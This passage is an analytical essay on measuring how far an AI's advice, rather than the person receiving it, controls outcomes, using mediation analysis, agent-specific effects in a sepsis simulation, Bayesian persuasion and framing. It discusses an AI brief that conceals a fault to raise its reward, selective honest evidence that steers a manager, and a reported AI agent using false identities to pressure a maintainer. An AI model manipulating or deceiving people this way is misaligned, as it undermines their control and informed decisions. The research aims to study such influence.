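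One of the experiments that Imai and colleagues reanalyse has the same structure as an AI's brief. In 1997, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public order report attached more importance to public order and were somewhat less tolerant of the rally, although the difference in tolerance was small relative to its margin of error. The researchers wanted to know whether the change in attitude caused the change in tolerance. They had randomised the reports but not the attitudes, and a student's political ideology could well have affected both attitude and tolerance.

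One remedy is to randomise the decision as well, by ordering some managers to sign and others to refuse. This would reveal the regional director's role, because the forced signatures would make no difference. But Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that even experiments can't overcome some of the threats to conclusions about mediators. For example, a works team that hears that head office forced the signature may treat the contract differently from one that the manager chose to sign. Imai and colleagues note that this can't happen under their framework's assumptions, where the outcome can depend on the mediator's value but not on how that value came about. That is a demanding assumption for human decisions, because people often care whether a choice was voluntary.

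### Combining two situations that never occur together

Even if nothing of this kind goes wrong, analysts can't observe the natural indirect effect directly when everybody gets the same brief, because it combines the works team's response to the plain brief with the manager's response to the slanted one. To calculate it from separate observations, they assume that the two responses are statistically independent. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, point out that nobody can normally test this assumption directly, because a test would need the same person under both conditions.

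Andrews and Didelez illustrate how the assumption can fail with a hypothetical gene. In people who don't have knee surgery, the gene slows their walking. In people who do, surgery removes that effect, but the gene causes scarring that lowers their quality of life. Within either group, the gene doesn't distort the relation between walking speed and quality of life. But it connects how fast a person would walk without surgery to what her quality of life would be with it. Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of this case. When quality of life was a yes-or-no outcome, the standard formula was wrong by at most 0.04, but because the effects were small, that could be an error of almost 70 per cent.

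They also give bounds that don't need the assumption. If there is no regional director, the bounds for the contract example put the natural direct effect between 0.04 and 0.14. The same reasoning puts the natural indirect effect between 0.54 and 0.64, or 72 to 85 per cent of the total effect. So in this example, the precise figure depends on the untestable assumption, but the conclusion that most of the effect passes through the manager does not. Bounds are often much less helpful. In one of the simulated cases, the direct effect could be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.57.

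The contract case also allows a better experiment, because the manager and the works team receive separate copies. The company could send a slanted copy to the manager and a plain one to the works team, then count the installations. If the original equations are right, it would find 72 per cent. Andrews and Didelez call such effects "separable", because they depend on splitting the message into a part that acts only through the mediator and a part that acts only in other ways. The split fails if the manager discusses her copy with the works team. It also can't be used when both routes run through the same reader, for instance if the slant makes the manager sign and also press the team to hurry.

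### Interventional effects as a reply

Some statisticians respond to these difficulties by asking what would happen if a lottery produced decisions in the same proportions as the other brief, rather than if each manager made the decision she would have made after reading it. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) describes the resulting "interventional" indirect effect as the effect of a shift in the distribution of the mediator. In the contract case, the works team reads the plain brief and the lottery produces signatures 90 per cent of the time rather than 20. Installations rise from 16 to 72 per cent, so the interventional indirect effect is also 0.56. An experimenter could run this lottery, so the definition doesn't need the independence assumption about situations that never occur together.

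Miles objects that the interventional indirect effect may not measure mediation at all. Suppose that in half of all companies the manager signs exactly when the brief is slanted, but the works team ignores her decision. In the other half, the works team follows her decision, but she signs half the time whichever brief she reads. The AI then affects no installation through a manager's decision. Yet the slant raises the signing rate across all companies from 25 to 75 per cent, and replacing each manager's decision with a lottery at those rates would raise installations by 50 percentage points in the second half, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25. Using a separate lottery for each kind of company would remove the error, but Miles shows that this fails if the brief helps to determine which kind a company is.

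VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Miles quotes, expected such cases to arise only in "extremely unusual settings". Miles replies that ruling them out requires a further assumption, and that even then the measure can point in the wrong direction. A regulator that wants to know what an AI does to a thousand managers may need only the effect of shifting their decisions as a group. But a manager who wants to know whether the AI acted through *her* can't use a measure that replaces her decision with a random draw.

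### Recent studies of AI advice

Recent experiments on AI advice mostly examine the first step, from the advice to the decision. Sivaraman and colleagues measured the quality of physicians' choices in written cases, so the choices had no patient outcomes. Their findings about that step still complicate the calculation. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent for physicians without advice. But when the recommendation was poor, many picked a treatment close to it, and these choices were far more often optimal than choices further away. If the physicians had always followed the recommendation, 31.8 per cent of their decisions would have been optimal instead of 56.3 per cent.

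A variable that records only acceptance or refusal would miss this. It would also miss the manager signing for one machine instead of ten, or insisting on a trial period. The mediation formula can handle a decision with many possible values, but the analyst then needs to know how the works team responds to each.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that if a person's initial decision already agreed with the AI's advice, her final decision can't show whether she relied on it. This applies to the 20 managers in every 100 who sign after either brief. Asking people to decide once before they see the advice helps to identify such cases, but it makes silence the reference message, so it doesn't show what the person would have done after honest advice.

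In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, talked to an AI and then decided again. With each version of the AI, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants switched from approval to rejection. Making the AI warmer or more personalised had no significant effect on the final decision, and the study found no evidence that either feature influenced people through trust. These results compare styles of AI with each other, so the conversation itself could still have had a large effect.

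### The person as a conduit

Even with perfect data, the indirect effect would not settle how much control the manager had. Imai and colleagues show that when a mediator has only two values, the indirect effect is the product of two terms. In the contract case, these are the effect of the slant on the signature, 0.7, and the effect of the signature on the installation after a plain brief, 0.8. The dependence test gave the same 0.8 as a measure of the manager's control, but in the mediation formula it measures how well her decision transmits the AI's influence. If the works team completed every signed order after either brief, the manager's decision would matter more after a plain brief, and the AI's indirect effect would rise from 0.56 to 0.70.

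The formula works the same way whether or not the mediator is a decision. Imai and colleagues discuss parents who have their child vaccinated against flu and sign a form that sets out the risks. A virologist might study antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might study the signing of the form, since parents who know the risks may skip the second dose. Likewise, if the company replaced its manager with a machine that signed 20 per cent of contracts after a plain brief and 90 per cent after a slanted one, every effect would stay the same.

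The formula also doesn't show a manager's control over the outcome when the AI has no influence on her decision. The AI's indirect effect is zero for the manager who had studied the supplier for a year and was certain to sign, even if the works team installs the equipment only because she signs. It is also zero for a manager who signs whenever the brief is slanted but whose works team ignores her.

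## Repeated decisions by an AI and a person

So far the AI has written one brief and the manager has made one decision. If the AI writes her a new brief every quarter, her first decision changes what happens on site, and the AI takes that into account in its next brief. The first brief then affects the outcome through her later decisions, the AI's later briefs and the condition of the equipment, which all affect one another. Mediation analysis with a single mediator can't separate these routes. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed agent-specific effects for this kind of problem. Their main example is the sepsis case, now with many rounds of treatment.

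### Two cases that path-specific effects get wrong

Suppose there are two rounds. In the first, the AI recommends treatment C, the clinician allows it, and the patient's condition changes. In the second, the AI makes another recommendation, the clinician allows that too, and the patient dies. Recommending treatment E in the first round would have saved the patient, and we want to know how much of that effect would have passed through the clinician.

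One way to define a path-specific effect is to let the clinician respond to a recommendation of E, while the patient still receives C unless the clinician overrides it and the AI's second recommendation stays the same. This works badly for a clinician who ignores the recommendations and responds only to the patient's condition, taking over whenever it is critical. As Triantafyllou and colleagues point out, the effect through such a clinician is always zero. Suppose that E would have made the patient critical after the first round, and that the clinician would then have taken over and saved the patient by giving the right drug. In the calculation, the patient still receives C and never becomes critical, so the clinician never takes over.

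Fixing this by letting the change of treatment affect the patient as well can produce a positive result even for a clinician who never overrides anything. If E is the better drug, the patient recovers in the calculation, which counts the recovery as an effect through the clinician even though the clinician did nothing.

### Three worlds

Agent-specific effects avoid both errors by combining three imagined versions of the same case, or "worlds":

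1. In world 1, the AI recommends E in the first round. The clinician, the AI and the patient then respond as they naturally would.
2. In world 2, the AI recommends C, and everyone again responds naturally.
3. In world 3, the AI recommends C. From then on, the clinician does whatever she did in world 1 and the AI does whatever it did in world 2, while the patient responds to the treatments that result.

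The clinician-specific effect is the chance of survival in world 3 minus the chance of survival in world 2. For the clinician who looks only at the patient, the worlds might be as follows:

| World | First recommendation | Patient after round one | Clinician in round two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | Critical | Takes over and gives the right drug | Survives |
| 2 | C | Stable | Lets the AI's treatment go ahead | Dies |
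| 3 | C | Stable | Takes over and gives the right drug | Survives |

The effect through her is 1, because her takeover alone saves a patient who would otherwise die. For the clinician who never overrides, world 3 is the same as world 2. The patient dies in both, so the effect through her is 0 even if E is the better drug.

In world 3, the clinician takes over from the AI even though the patient is stable, which she would never do. The table also assumes that the drug works on a stable patient. If it helped only critical patients, the patient would die in world 3 and the effect through her would be 0, even though her takeover saved the patient in world 1. So the measure counts only what her changed decisions would achieve without the change in the patient that prompted them.

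In the general definition, a is the alternative action, a* is the reference action and N is the group of agents whose part we want to measure:

- Agent-specific effect = P(y under do(A = a*) and I) − P(y under do(A = a*))

I is a set of interventions that gives each later action by a member of N the value it would have had under do(A = a), and each later action by anyone else the value it would have had under do(A = a*). For a run that has already happened, world 2 is what happened, so the second term is 1 if outcome y occurred and 0 if it did not. An ordinary path-specific effect cannot express this because it compares only two worlds, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that a generalised version with a third world can.

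### What the data leave open

Agent-specific effects have the same problem as the example of the analyst who advised both the manager and the works team, with the patient in the analyst's position. The clinician has to respond to the patient's condition as it would be after E, while the outcome develops from the same patient's condition after C. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, even experimental data can't in general determine the effect.

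They add an assumption called noise monotonicity. It says that we can rank the possible values of each variable so that a higher draw of that variable's random term never produces a lower-ranked value, whatever the circumstances. The manager's equation has this property, because raising u can turn a signature into a refusal but never the reverse. For a decision with two possible values, the assumption excludes managers who would sign after a plain brief and refuse after a slanted one. It therefore fixes the probability that the slant made the difference to the installation at 0.82, the lower end of the range that the table for the contract case allowed. (For the signature alone, the probability is 70 out of 90, or 0.78. The figure for the installation is higher because the works team leaves one signed order in five undone after a plain brief.)

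With more than two values, the answer depends on the ranking. Suppose the manager can refuse, lease or buy, and 100 managers respond like this:

| Brief | Refuse | Lease | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Slanted | 20 | 30 | 50 |

One manager leased the equipment after the slanted brief. If the options are ranked refuse, lease, buy, she is one of the 21st to 50th managers in line, all of whom would have refused after the plain brief, so the slant certainly made the difference. If the options are ranked lease, refuse, buy, she is one of the first 30, who lease after either brief, so the slant made no difference. Nothing in the table favours either ranking. Treatments for sepsis have no natural order either, so whoever runs the analysis has to choose one.

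Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that assuming noise monotonicity does not worsen a model's fit, because a noise-monotonic model can be built to reproduce any pattern of behaviour exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the assumption. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, object to relying on a single causal model when many models fit the same data but give different counterfactual answers. They calculate the range of answers across all the models that fit. In a sepsis simulator, the range for the probability of a single step was about 0.14 wide on average, and in an unpredictable grid world it was 0.65 wide, or 0.55 with two extra assumptions. They mainly criticise a different modelling assumption, but their objection also applies to noise monotonicity. Uncertainty about single steps can compound over a long run,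 so the range for a whole course of treatment may be much wider than 0.14.

Once the analyst has accepted the assumption and chosen the rankings, the calculation extends Pearl's three steps by one extra run of the model:

1. Draw a set of background conditions that fits everything that happened in the actual run.
2. Run the model under those conditions with the alternative recommendation, and write down what the clinician does.
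3. Run it again under the same conditions with the AI's original recommendations and the clinician's decisions from step 2.
4. Repeat, and take the share of runs in which the patient survives.

Because the patient died in the actual run, that share is the clinician-specific effect. The estimate is unbiased if the assumption holds for the chosen rankings.

### The sepsis simulation

Both the clinician and the AI in the experiment were computer programs. Each simulated patient had four vital signs and a one in five chance of diabetes. In each round, the AI recommended one of the eight possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The clinician either accepted the recommendation or replaced it. Treatment succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or went home before then.

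Triantafyllou and colleagues gave the clinician and the AI reason to disagree by training the clinician's policy on the simulator's true probabilities and the AI's on altered ones, in which antibiotics worked better and vasopressors worse than they did in the simulator. A trust level, the same in every situation, set how often the simulated clinician let the AI's treatment stand, so the clinician was no more likely to override a dangerous recommendation than a sensible one. By contrast, many physicians in the experiment on sepsis advice described earlier chose treatments close to a poor recommendation without accepting it outright.

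For each trust level, Triantafyllou and colleagues took 100 runs in which the patient died. They tried every alternative action open to the AI or the clinician and kept those with a total effect of at least 0.8, meaning that the patient would probably not have died at that point. This left 9,197 alternative actions, counting both the AI's and the clinician's. They estimated each effect from 100 sets of background conditions.

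At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the clinician's changed decisions could have produced most of the improvement even if the AI's recommendations had stayed the same. The 40 per cent does not measure how often clinicians matter in general, because the sample contains only deaths and only alternatives that would very probably have prevented them.

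The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust. The repaired path-specific effect stayed positive at full trust, which is the error described above. The effect of the clinician's own alternative actions through the AI's later recommendations rose with trust. Repeating the analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of rankings gave similar patterns.

This offers some reassurance about the averages, but less about any single patient. In a second simulation, where six agents moved across a graph and the true causal model was known, Triantafyllou and colleagues could check their estimates for 854 alternative actions against the correct answers. Small errors in the agents' estimated behaviour did little harm, but a wrong ranking could make the estimates much worse. A fully reversed ranking did relatively little damage, as expected, because reversing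 a ranking leaves the counterfactual answers unchanged.

### Dividing an effect among the agents and the patient

The effect through the clinician and the effect through the AI need not add up to the effect through both, because some improvements need both of them to respond. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's whole effect in two stages. The first stage separates what runs through the agents' later decisions from what runs through the patient's condition:

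- Total counterfactual effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

In their example, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation at step 10 and gives mechanical ventilation, and the patient's treatment fails. If she had given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have had a 0.82 probability of success. This comparison changes the clinician's action, so it measures the effect of overriding the AI's recommendation, not the effect of the recommendation itself.

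The total agent-specific effect is the chance of success if the treatment at step 10 stays as it was but the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have after the override. It is about 0.374. The reverse state-specific effect is the change from 0.82 to 0.374, or about −0.446. It measures how far the chance of success would fall if the override had influenced all the later decisions but had not reached the patient directly. So about 46 per cent of the effect runs through later decisions and 54 per cent through the patient's condition.

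The formula has the same form as Pearl's identity for direct and indirect effects, but with the two routes exchanged. If we treat the works team as part of the environment in the contract case, the 0.75 divides into 0.56 through the manager and 0.19 through the environment. The environment's share includes the whole interaction of 0.07. Pearl's version counts the interaction in the manager's share instead, which raises her share to 0.63. The percentages for the sepsis patient depend on the same kind of choice.

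The second stage uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the effect between the clinician and the AI. Suppose that the effect through the clinician alone were 0.10 and the effect through the AI alone 0.16. These add up to 0.26, and the remaining 0.114 of the agents' part occurs only when both respond. The Shapley value splits this remainder equally, so the clinician gets 0.157 and the AI 0.217. The starting figures are invented, but the result matches the split that the published example implies. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes exactly the whole effect, gives nothing to an agent who adds nothing, treats equal contributors equally and never lowers an agent's share when that agent's contributions grow.

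Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the division on 600 failed runs of the sepsis simulator, selecting 8,728 alternative actions from them. The separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from the effect through both by up to 95 per cent, so the second stage matters in practice. The clinician's share again fell to zero when the clinician fully trusted the AI.

They also suggest using the division to assign blame. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could perhaps foresee how the patient would respond to an override, and what she would do next, but not what the AI would recommend. They would then give her 73.5 per cent of the blame, leaving out the AI's 0.217. But she could foresee a 0.60 chance of saving the patient, which was already a very good reason to override. It is not obvious why she should be blamed less because the true chance was even higher.

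### Advisers and later uses

Another experiment in the follow-up comes closer to an AI that acts only through what it tells others. A language model, the planner, instructs two trained programs to fetch and deliver objects in a grid world. When Triantafyllou and colleagues forced the planner to instruct one program to fetch a green object instead of a pink one, the whole effect on the reward ran through that program. In a separate test, they forced the program to pick up the green object. The planner then sent it to a different destination, but the planner's share of the effect was zero because its instructions change nothing unless a program carries them out.

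The same would be true of any AI that only advises. If the AI only writes briefs to the manager and can't reach the works team, its later briefs get no share of their own, however persuasive they are. Her later decisions in world 1 already include her response to them, so the measure counts their influence as hers. It therefore can't distinguish a manager who changed her own mind from one persuaded by the AI's next brief. The AI in the sepsis simulation does get a share, because its treatment goes ahead unless the clinician intervenes.

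Later work has mostly applied these ideas to teams of AI agents, not to people. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) presents agent-specific effects as part of the theoretical basis for tracing failures in systems of several language models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies interventions and Shapley values to the steps of a language-model agent's run. It samples a new decision at one step, then has the agent make every later decision again.

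Redrawing every step after the one being tested can be misleading. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a chain of four steps. A retrieval step decides the outcome, partly directly and partly through a tool call that usually follows it, and the other two steps affect nothing. If the later steps run with fresh randomness, the first of those two steps has exactly the same measured effect as the retrieval. Reusing the original randomness for the later steps, as the sampling method for agent-specific effects also does, reduces the measured effect of both to zero. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval also scores exactly zero, because its two routes to the outcome cancel out.

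Mahale concludes that records of an AI's decisions should include the randomness behind them. He notes that the European Union's AI Act has given people a right to an explanation of certain decisions since August 2026, but that the EU has postponed the record-keeping duties for many high-risk systems until December 2027. A developer could store the random numbers a program uses. Nobody can record the randomness in a clinician's decisions, so for people the background conditions will always have to be inferred under an assumption like noise monotonicity.

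### The person who approves everything

The simulation's zero at full trust follows from the definition, because world 3 is the same as world 2 for a clinician who never overrides. Triantafyllou and colleagues infer from the pattern that the measure could be used to gauge how much a clinician trusts an AI. But the measure would also be zero for a clinician who studied every recommendation closely and found them all acceptable, including the alternative.

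The zero also depends on how the modeller describes the clinician's decision, even if her behaviour stays the same. The simulation treats approval as a single action, whatever she approves. Suppose instead that the model records which treatment she orders, and that treatments reach the patient only through her orders. A clinician who approves everything would then order E in world 1 and C in world 2. In world 3 she would order everything she ordered in world 1, so the patient would receive exactly those treatments and the clinician-specific effect would equal the total effect rather than zero.

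The contract case has a similar ambiguity. Of every 100 managers, 20 would sign after either brief, and 70 sign only because of the slant. If the AI sends only slanted briefs, both groups approve every contract, so their records are the same. The first description of the clinician resembles the 20, whose decisions stay the same whichever brief they receive, and the second resembles the 70, whose decisions depend on the AI's message.

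On either description, the clinician could still have refused. The dependence test measures what happens to the patient when her decision is set to an override from outside. In the example, an override at step 10 gave a 0.82 chance of success. The agent-specific effect measures whether her decisions change when the AI's recommendation is changed. A clinician can therefore score highly on the first and zero on the second. Mahale finds the same thing in software. Redrawing a decision that never varies returns the same decision every time, so its measured effect is zero however much depends on it. He calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and advises reading any zero alongside how often the decision changed.

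For a clinician who has approved every recommendation so far, that figure is zero too, and more records of her approvals would not help. A hospital could learn more from a training exercise in which the AI recommends something she has good reason to reject. If she rejects it, her approval depends at least partly on her own judgement. If she approves it, in practice the AI has been choosing the treatment, although she could have stopped it at any time.

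## Informing, persuading and framing

The effects measured so far do not depend on how the AI's message changed the decision. They would be the same for the engineer's honest report as for the slanted brief, yet most people would say that the report left the manager in control and that the slant did not. To test that judgement, we have to separate three ways in which a brief can change what she decides:

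- **Informing** changes her decision by giving her true and relevant evidence. For example, the brief reports that the supplier's machines failed 2 of 40 inspections.
- **Persuading** changes it by an argument or appeal intended to move her towards a particular choice. The brief argues that she should sign by Friday because the discount ends then.
- **Framing** changes it by presenting the same facts differently. The brief tells her that the machines passed 95 per cent of inspections, not that they failed 5 per cent.

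A single sentence can inform, persuade and frame at once. On a common view, informing leaves control with the person, because evidence affects her only through her own judgement of what it shows. Framing takes control away, because a change of wording gives her nothing new to judge. Persuasion falls between the two, depending on the appeal.

### Steering a rational person with true evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who steers a judge using only true evidence. Both know that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so he convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can choose what kind of investigation to carry out but must report its result honestly. The judge knows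 exactly how the investigation works.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, he would convict the 30 defendants in every 100 who are guilty. But the prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation, which returns an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge can calculate what such a result means:

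- P(guilty given an incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

That is just enough for him to convict. Of every 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones get this result, so the conviction rate rises from 0 to 60 per cent, even though the judge knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

After each result, the judge believes exactly what the evidence supports, but the evidence doesn't make his verdicts more accurate overall. If he acquitted everyone, he would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, he convicts 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people and acquits the other 40, so he is again right in 70 cases. An investigation that revealed the truth would have made him right in all 100.

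The same reasoning can reproduce the contract case with a perfectly rational manager. Suppose 20 in every 100 suppliers are suitable, and a suitable supplier earns the company 3.5 times what an unsuitable one costs it. The manager should then sign if the supplier has at least a two in nine chance of being suitable. The plain brief reports the result of a strict trial that only the 20 suitable suppliers pass, so she signs 20 contracts in every 100. The slanted brief reports the result of an easy trial that the 20 suitable suppliers and 70 of the others pass. A supplier that passes the easy trial has a 20 in 90 chance of being suitable, which is exactly two in nine, so she signs 90.

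These are the two signing rates in the original table, but here the only slant is in the AI's choice of trial. The AI has told her nothing false, and she knows how easy the trial was. The profit from the 20 good contracts cancels the loss from the 70 bad ones, so the company does no better than if she had signed nothing.

If the manager can insist on the strict trial, she should, because signing only after a strict trial would earn the company the profit from 20 good contracts and none of the losses. But using this to defend the claim that informing preserves control gives up the claim, because her control would then depend on having a say over which evidence she gets, and not only on whether the evidence is true and she is free to weigh it. If she has no such say, signing is as good a response as any to what she knows, and the AI can still choose whether she signs 20 contracts or 90.

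Her rationality does limit the AI. Her beliefs after the trial must average out to the 20 per cent she started with, so no honest trial can produce more than 90 signatures. If she mistook the easy trial for the strict one, the AI could run a trial that every supplier passes and collect all 100. Knowing how the evidence was selected gives her some protection, but a second, independent source would protect her better. If her own engineers had already run the strict trial, the AI's choice of trial would make no difference.

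### The same facts in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes to combat a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
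| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die | 22% |

Both groups had the same choice, because if 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die. But the wording changed the share of people who chose the certain option by 50 percentage points.

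Each student saw only one wording, so the percentages don't show how many would have chosen differently under the other. The choice must have depended on the wording for at least 50 in every 100 students, and possibly for as many as 94. The other 6 to 50 would have chosen the same programme either way, so they don't seem to have lost any control to the wording.

The students' answers may also be less irrational than they look. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. A student who read the sentences this way had a reason to prefer the certain option under the first wording and avoid it under the second. On this reading, the two wordings gave different information, so the experiment is partly a case of informing. The choices were also hypothetical, so the students had little reason to work out that the two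 descriptions matched.

Suppose, though, that a student understood both wordings correctly and would still have switched. Every description of the programmes has to use some wording, and if she has no preference between them independent of the description, there is no earlier choice for the wording to override. Whoever writes the question then decides for her, even if they have no interest in what she picks. This is the problem of the reference message again, because a frame can only take control away from her compared with some other message that would have given her more.

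That other message could be a description that includes both wordings. A manager who reads that the machines passed 38 of 40 inspections and failed 2 can see that both figures describe the same record and ask herself why one sounds better. Framing can also improve a decision. A leaflet may tell patients that a drug halves their risk of a stroke, or that it lowers the risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If patients already know their starting risk, both versions give them the same facts, but the second makes it easier to see how little the drug would do for them.

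Contrary to the common view, the prosecutor could steer even a perfectly rational person through his choice of investigation, but framing would not affect her. She would treat the two descriptions of the disease programmes as the same and make the same choice under either.

### Reasons a person can weigh and reject

Another approach looks at how a message changes someone's mind rather than whether it contains new facts. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) contrast persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid scrutiny. On this view, an argument leaves the manager in control because she can check it against everything else she knows, and it moves her only if she accepts it. If she reads in the brief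 that she should sign because the discount ends on Friday, she can check the date or decide that the discount is too small to matter.

To apply this to AI, we need a definition of the influence that does not respect control. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, propose one for AI systems that act only by producing text. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits it, and if at least one of these things causes the response:

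- The communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
- The person is under pressure, because the system will impose some cost if she does not do as it says.

A response benefits the system if it improves the system's score on its objective, such as the reward it receives in training. The system doesn't have to intend anything, which avoids the difficult question of whether an AI can have intentions. If the slanted brief conceals a fault in the equipment and the AI's reward rises with each installation, the brief is manipulative because it gives the manager a false belief that benefits the AI.

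Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad. It covers a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs, which may bypass deliberation, though many people would not call it manipulation. It also covers a story with a plot twist and a joke that briefly makes the listener believe something false. They accept this because they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it is harmless. That makes sense for monitoring a system, but a law banning manipulation would need a narrower test. The definition excludes failed attempts. It would not cover a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

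The definition is also too narrow to cover an AI that behaves like the prosecutor. The manager who reads about the easy trial deliberates well, believes exactly what the evidence supports and faces no penalty for refusing. None of the three conditions applies, so the brief isn't manipulative under this definition, even though the AI has raised her signing rate from 20 to 90 per cent for its own benefit and left the company worse off.

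Extending the definition to cover evidence that an AI selects for its own benefit would make it cover every lawyer's closing speech and every job application, since people who argue for something usually choose the evidence that helps them. The reader of a job application knows that the applicant chose what to include and can ask for a reference. Control seems to depend on whether the person can get the evidence that the persuader left out, and we can't determine that from the wording of the message or the person's state of mind when reading it.

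Kenton and colleagues report that philosophers have had trouble saying what counts as bypassing rational deliberation. If the manager signs because the brief made her afraid of losing the discount, she may have deliberated about the fear, ignored it or never noticed it. We would have to look at what happened between her reading the brief and signing the contract to find out which.

### Two routes through one decision

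The calculations so far have treated the manager's decision as a single step, but the brief can influence her choice in two ways. It can change what she believes about the supplier, and it can change what she pays attention to or how she feels. The claim that an AI "only informed" her then means, fairly precisely, that all its influence on her choice came through her beliefs.

In principle, we can measure each route the same way we measure the total effect that passes through the manager. To measure the belief route, we give her the beliefs she would have after the slanted brief and the feelings she would have after the plain one, then compare how often she signs with how often she does after the plain brief. This works reasonably well if the brief affects her beliefs and feelings separately and nothing else connects the two.

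Usually something, such as how much the manager trusts the brief, affects both what she believes and how she feels about the deal. The calculation then requires her to trust the brief as she would a slanted one when she forms her beliefs, and as she would a plain one when she forms her feelings. This makes her trust a recanting witness, like the analyst who had to give two different pieces of advice. The size of the effect depends on how often the same manager would trust both briefs, which data from separate groups of readers can't show.

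Suppose that 50 managers in every 100 trust the plain brief, and that 50 in every 100 trust the slanted one. A manager who trusts a brief believes that the equipment is good value and also feels at ease about the deal, and either of these is enough to make her sign. So 50 managers sign after either brief. The experiment can't tell us whether these are the same people:

| Who trusts the slanted brief | Managers who sign after a plain brief | Managers who sign with beliefs from the slanted brief and feelings from the plain one | Effect through beliefs |
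|---|---|---|---|
| The same 50 who trust the plain one | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The 50 who distrust the plain one | 50 | 100 | 50 points |

Even if the company randomised the briefs, surveyed every manager about her trust, beliefs and feelings, and knew exactly how each affects the others, it couldn't tell whether the effect through beliefs is zero or 50 percentage points. The effect would be zero under noise monotonicity, which implies that the same managers trust both briefs, but the company would have to assume noise monotonicity.

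Checking that every sentence in the brief is true doesn't help either, because true sentences can still frighten a reader, or wear her out if there are too many of them.

A developer claiming that its AI only informed people therefore needs other evidence. It could show that the message did not change how much people trusted it or what they paid attention to, or that feelings don't affect the kind of decision in question. Or it could give one group of managers the facts in a bare table and another group the same facts in the AI's prose. If both groups signed equally often, the prose would have made no difference overall. This comparison is useful but not conclusive, because a table also presents facts in a particular way, and the prose might have persuaded some managers while putting off others. A critic who claims that the AI worked *only* on people's feelings needs the same kind of evidence.

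It is also unclear which effects should count as informing. Suppose an honest brief warns the manager that the machine has injured two workers. She believes the warning, becomes afraid, and refuses to sign because of the fear. The brief affects her beliefs and, through them, her feelings. Most people would probably say the brief informed her, since the fear suits the facts. If the brief had aroused the same fear about a harmless machine, they would say it had played on her emotions. But the arrows in the graph would be the same in both cases, so someone has to judge whether the feeling is appropriate.

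### How far AI can move opinions

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure attitudes, meaning how strongly people agree with a statement. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

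The models received one of eight strategies at random. Models instructed to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for those instructed only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well than giving facts, and adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

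Informing people requires true evidence, and the changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. These results therefore don't establish that AI persuades mainly by informing people. Most claims were accurate, at 81 per cent across the whole study. But one version of GPT-4o, which was among the most persuasive models, was less accurate when instructed to use facts: 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

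The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A better reason for doubt is that inaccurate claims had no additional association with persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

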